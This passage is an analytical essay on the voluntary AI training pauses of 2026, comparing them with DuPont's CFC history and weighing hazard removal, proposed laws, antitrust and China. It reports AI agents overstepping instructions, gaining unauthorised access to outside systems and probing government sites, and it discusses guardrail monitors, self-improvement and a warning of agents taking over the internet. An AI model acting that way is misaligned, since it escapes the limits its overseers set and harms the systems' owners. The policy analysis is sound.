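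Companies list every risk they can think of in a share filing, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings don't measure how much a pause would cost. A company seeking investors also has reason to make its safety commitments sound cheap. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and the costs it would accept for safety. Even so, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

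Anthropic's support for a joint slowdown doesn't prove that it expects to profit from one. Its *Form S-1* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its managers can therefore support a limit that would lower its profits. Restraint may also help the company keep its staff. Nolan reports a warning in the filing that employees, many of whom joined because of the safety mission, might leave if they felt Anthropic was not living up to it.

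Better evidence would be a forecast of each developer's earnings with and without a common limit, like the one Smith Barney made for the cigarette companies.

### Are old models a replacement in DuPont's sense?

Old models meet only part of the definition of a replacement product. The developer owns them and already sells them, so they are ready. But customers were buying them before the pause, so they don't replace what the developer gave up.

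DuPont was in a similar position in 1986, when it favoured a freeze on CFC production but had not yet offered to stop. A company can accept such a freeze without a replacement product because it keeps its existing sales. A training pause is closer to this freeze than to DuPont's later decision to give up CFCs entirely. However, the AI developer's income is less secure because a model loses value when a better one appears, whereas a tonne of CFC-12 cooled as well in 1990 as it had in 1980.

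Regulation would also benefit developers selling old models less than it benefited DuPont, whose new refrigerants few other companies could make. Every frontier developer has old models, and open-weight models are nearly as good. A ban on more capable systems would keep old models from becoming obsolete, which is valuable, but it would not give any one developer a scarce product to sell.

HFCs could also cool without the chlorine that made CFCs harmful to the ozone layer, whereas an older AI model is less dangerous mainly because it can do less.

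The danger of frontier AI may come from the same ability that customers pay for. Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Breaking into a system takes much the same skill as repairing one, because both require reading unfamiliar code, noticing a mistake and working out what it makes possible. Anthropic's customers use its models heavily for programming, so it could not easily remove that skill and keep their business.

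### Could a developer remove the hazard and keep the product?

The best case for separating a model's hazards from its commercial value starts from the fact that models can be dangerous for different reasons. A model may contain information on how to make a pathogen more infectious, or it may be able to pursue a goal for days without supervision. A developer might be able to remove one of these hazards and keep most of what customers want. There are three main ways to try.

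**Narrow systems** do one kind of work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists understand diseases and design drugs. It can't write a computer virus or make plans. If a developer could sell many such systems, each for one valuable task, it could earn money without building a general model.

But businesses buy general models because one product can write code, draft contracts and check accounts. Replacing a general model would take many narrow systems, and some tasks combine skills in ways that nobody could prepare for. Google DeepMind made AlphaFold's predictions free to use, so AlphaFold's scientific success is not evidence of comparable revenue.

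Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In 2022, researchers at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported altering a program that designed medicines. The program predicted toxicity so that it could avoid harmful molecules, and the researchers used the same ability to seek them out. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

**Non-agentic systems** answer questions but don't pursue goals. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed one called Scientist AI. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The system would have no aims of its own, so it would have no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. Scientists could use it to find promising experiments, then decide for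 themselves which to carry out.

If this worked, a system that only answered questions would resemble DuPont's refrigerants more closely than an old model does, because it could become more knowledgeable without becoming more dangerous in this way. The commercial objection is that customers increasingly pay for systems that act. Thompson traces the rise of agents to a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, and says they use an enormous amount of computing. A company that charges by use earns more from an agent that works for hours than from a system that answers one question. A developer that sold only answers might lose much of that income.

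Users could also turn an answering system back into an agent. A user could ask it which step is most likely to achieve a goal, have a simple program carry out the step, report the result and ask again. This loop would pursue the goal even though the system itself has none. Thompson built his own harness with help from AI. He found it very difficult, but others will probably find it easier as AI gets better at writing software. The developer could try to refuse questions that are part of such a loop, but many of them would look like ordinary requests for advice.

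Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and other software would block the action if the chance was too high. A developer could then keep selling its existing agents, but it would rely on Scientist AI to recognise harm that a very capable agent might be trying to hide.

**Models without dangerous knowledge** are the closest parallel to the chemical case. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, tested the idea. The researchers filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training text, then built several models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subject, with no observed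 loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

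A developer might lose little revenue by selling such a model, because most companies that buy programming help would not notice if it knew less about pathogens. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. Not every breach is dangerous, so the share of revenue that depends on dangerous uses is probably smaller.

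However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than frontier models, and a more capable system might work out the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned. Filtering is suited to dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, but much less to hacking, where the danger comes largely from general skill with software, or to an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

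A filtered model is therefore closer to HCFC-22, which reduced the harm to ozone without ending it, than to an HFC. But if a law targeted biological weapons, a developer that filtered its training data well could have a real replacement and a reason to want its rivals to meet the same standard.

Filtering would not offer the same escape from a law aimed at AI that improves AI. On Mowshowitz's reading, that ability is the core of Anthropic's business plan, so removing it would remove what the company hopes to build. A non-agentic system might eventually help, but it is at an earlier stage of development than DuPont's refrigerants were in 1986.

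## What have the AI slowdowns of 2026 led to in law?

By early December 2026, no legislature had turned any of the year's AI slowdowns into a binding rule. Legislatures had had little time to do so, since OpenAI disclosed the earliest slowdown in August. In other industries, most of the restraints that became law took two to seven years to get there.

| Made public | Who | Stage | What they did | Length |
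|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training | Paused some training of models it was preparing to release | Two weeks |
| About 1 September | Anthropic | Training | Paused training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| 12 September | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind | None | Called for slower development | None given |
| 26 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use | Halted work on its most advanced models | 6 to 11 days |
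| 30 November | Anthropic | Training | Delayed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Internal use | Promised to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days for each model |

Incidents in which AI agents overstepped their instructions prompted the training pauses of August and September, but Anthropic took its November measures as a precaution.

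OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, the training stage where a model learns by trial and error. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI's, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

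Reports differ on how long OpenAI's second pause lasted. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), it began hours after a disclosure on 25 September. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would mean the pause began before the disclosure. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the company had also stopped using its most advanced models internally.

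Anthropic's November delay applies to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company will not start pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more.

The September statements came within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in the morning. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed later. None of them stopped any work that day, but Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

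None of the voluntary measures involved withdrawing a model that customers were paying for. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but outsiders can't easily check this. Online critics of the August pause asked what evidence they would ever see that the safeguards were ready (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Some suspected that companies might start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly.

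OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If a pause in training freed machines for customers, OpenAI would have given up less than it seemed to. But Liu reports that OpenAI estimates its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. The company will still need that extra computing after training resumes.

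### What is binding so far

California's SB 53 binds the largest developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, before any of these slowdowns. It requires them to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Lawfare notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and that start-ups dispute whether this spares them the cost.

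AI companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The early frameworks included promises to hold back a model if its dangers exceeded its safeguards. They gave legislators something to copy and made it hard to argue that the requirement was impractical. Anthropic also endorsed the bill.

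But the companies' example was only one influence on SB 53. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report also shaped the law. Companies also didn't have to give up a product to publish a framework, so whether they had a replacement hardly mattered.

SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework promises. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework, California could fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking the promise. Anthropic earned that much in under eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI would not have to wait, and Anthropic could later drop the promise by publishing the change and its reasons.

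The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Neither the Act nor SB 53 limits how fast a company may improve its models.

The US government has relied on voluntary measures and pressure on individual companies. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a government institute test their models, so voluntary practice came first here too. Giving officials access counts as restraint only if the company delays a release to allow testing.

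On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This 19-day halt to sales was a stronger measure than any developer's voluntary pause in the table. The order bound only one company, so it was not a binding rule as defined here. It also came two months before OpenAI disclosed its first pause. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is licensing in practice.

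The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may owe more to the developers' example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, and that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. But advocating these steps does not oblige any company to take them, and admitting evaluators does not in itself slow AI development.

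Congress has not passed a limit on frontier development. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The bills are meant to restrain China and would not slow American developers.

The pauses may have helped Congress take the danger seriously, but it is hard to separate their effect from that of the incidents that prompted them. Berkowitz reports that legislators were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. That pressure had begun before the four statements of 12 September.

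A federal limit would also have to get past the president. Trump thinks fears of AI are overblown, according to Condon, and said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions. Even so, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

### What the developers want from a law

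In June, Anthropic stressed that it wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By November both had published proposals for common limits.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out a three-step plan. Companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei explained that pacing is meant to give companies enough time to make their models safe and evaluators enough time to confirm it.

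His November essay turned this into five principles for legislation, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes much of the detail:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
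- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give independent evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

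The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor, which builds the next, without human involvement or understanding. Developers already use AI to write code and to make their chips run more efficiently, so a law has to distinguish routine help from full automation. A waiting period makes an exact boundary unnecessary because it delays every use of the new model that would make future models more capable.

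OpenAI's proposal would limit capability itself. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

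One proposal is to measure capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. CFC limits were simpler in this respect because regulators could measure the chemicals in tonnes.

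OpenAI has asked for international rules too. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Altman made a similar case to the UN Security Council that month.

### Why antitrust law matters

A developer can legally slow down by itself, but competitors that agree to slow down together may violate American antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to limit competition. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

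A good purpose is a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. An agreement to delay more capable AI would have a very different aim, but rivals would still be agreeing on how fast to improve a technology.

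However, competitors are generally free to jointly ask the government for a law. If Congress sets the limit, each company only has to obey the statute and needs no agreement with its rivals. Cigarette makers avoided their antitrust problem this way. Congress could instead exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law, but an exemption would not bind a developer that refused to join.

An exemption that is too broad could also do harm. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. An exemption that covered the timing of safety tests but not prices would put these benefits at less risk. Even then, a shared delay would affect which products customers could buy and when.

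### Would common limits give developers a stake in the rule?

Developers could profit from a waiting period, but less than from a joint halt to training. A halt might save them enough on research computing to make up for slower growth. During a waiting period they would keep training, so they would save little and get less use out of each new model.

Suppose a developer would earn 100 with no waiting period, 97 if every developer had to wait, and 85 if it waited alone. Its stake in the rule, R − N, is −3, so on profit alone it would prefer no rule. But if its managers have decided to wait whatever their rivals do, a rule raises its earnings from 85 to 97. A company can therefore have a financial reason to seek a law that holds its rivals to the limit it has set itself, even if it has no replacement product and would earn the most with no limit.

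This reasoning only partly applies to Anthropic, which voluntarily waits 14 days but wants the law to require 60 to 90. The case for evaluators is simpler, because Anthropic has already accepted that burden and a law would add it only for competitors that have not.

Anthropic, which had to withdraw two models in June, also has reason to want clearer procedures. Amodei would let the government block releases, training and internal use when the risk to the public is unacceptable, but only through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A predictable rule, even a fairly strict one, might suit the company better than the present uncertainty. A law could also prevent something harsher, such as the ban Sanders wants. DuPont had a similar reason to prefer an international limit in 1986.

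Amodei does not ask for some other benefits that companies often seek from regulation. Cosmetics companies wanted a federal law that overrode state laws, and cigarette makers wanted protection from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei arguing that a federal AI law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability. If Amodei holds to that position, a federal law would be worth less to Anthropic, which makes it less likely that his main aim is commercial.

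Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its November measures, so investors did not treat them as a heavy loss. But a few hours of trading are weak evidence, particularly without a comparison with the wider market, and the measures were small. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that when the four heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September, global markets fell the following Monday.

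### Regulatory capture and distrust

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics replied that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Berkowitz reports that after the September statements, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law made them, and said a refusal would expose their proposals as "just another bid for regulatory capture".

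Anthropic's November delay partly meets that test, since no law required it and no incident prompted it. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence because it followed a security failure that the company had to fix anyway. Neither shows that a developer could slow down alone for long. The companies are asking for a rule mainly because they expect to lose customers to rivals during a long pause.

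Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley also argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. That depends more on the rule's details than on whether the leaders support it. A waiting period that applied only to models more capable than any before them would slow the leaders while companies further behind kept catching up. A requirement to prove that safeguards are adequate at each threshold could help the leaders if the proof were expensive, because large companies could more easily afford it.

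Olson reports that the investor Gavin Baker thinks Amodei is sincere, but also thinks his proposals would help Anthropic's business in the long run. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

Amodei's November principles answer part of that objection by giving powers to the government. But the evaluators may be too close to the companies. Anthropic has suggested METR, an independent evaluation group, but Olson reports that sceptics object to its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Many safety organisations employ former staff of the developers or accept free use of their models.

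Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors work for a regulator, while Anthropic invited its evaluators and could ask them to leave. The comparison would be much closer if a government agency licensed the evaluators, decided where they worked and paid them from a levy on the whole industry. Without a system like this, competitors have little reason to trust reports that a rival is keeping its promises. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that pacing needs to be "predictable, verifiable" and to apply to every frontier company.

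The Internet Governance Project (2026) disputes one of the main reasons for slowing down, the claim that self-improving AI will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If it is right, the case for a waiting period is much weaker, because the period exists to slow self-improvement. The case for testing and incident reports would remain, since agents have already got into systems they were not supposed to enter.

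### China

A limit that applied only to American companies could let Chinese developers catch up. Berkowitz reported in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down, but only by as much as they lead, before projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. He wants tighter controls on chip exports, which could lengthen the lead, and talks with China on safety.

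This objection is much stronger against a long pause than against a short wait. If the American lead were six months, a rule that caused a two-month delay would leave four months of it, but a two-year delay would be four times as long as the lead and would erase it unless China also slowed down or lost access to the chips it needed.

Many American businesses use open-weight Chinese models as an alternative to American frontier models because they are cheaper and easier to customise. Olson suggests that a serious attempt to control AI could lead to restrictions on the Chinese models, which many businesses would resist.

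### Are the steps too small?

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports several of Amodei's principles but considers the steps far too small. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every model improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

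Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, gives corresponding delays of about two weeks and four weeks. In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement happens once, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects accumulate.

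Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He wants American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China they are serious, and then to seek an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

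They also disagree about what to limit. Lifland favours capping the computing power companies use for AI research rather than blocking models that fail a safety test. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, and he doubts officials could avoid disputed judgements about which models are too dangerous. He still thinks a government should have the power to block such models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

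A weak rule can become stricter, as the Montreal Protocol did when governments replaced a 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. Amodei's proposal allows for this by letting an agency extend the waiting period, and Lifland sees some value in Anthropic practising the method now. But governments had three years between the first CFC limit and the phase-out, whereas Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.
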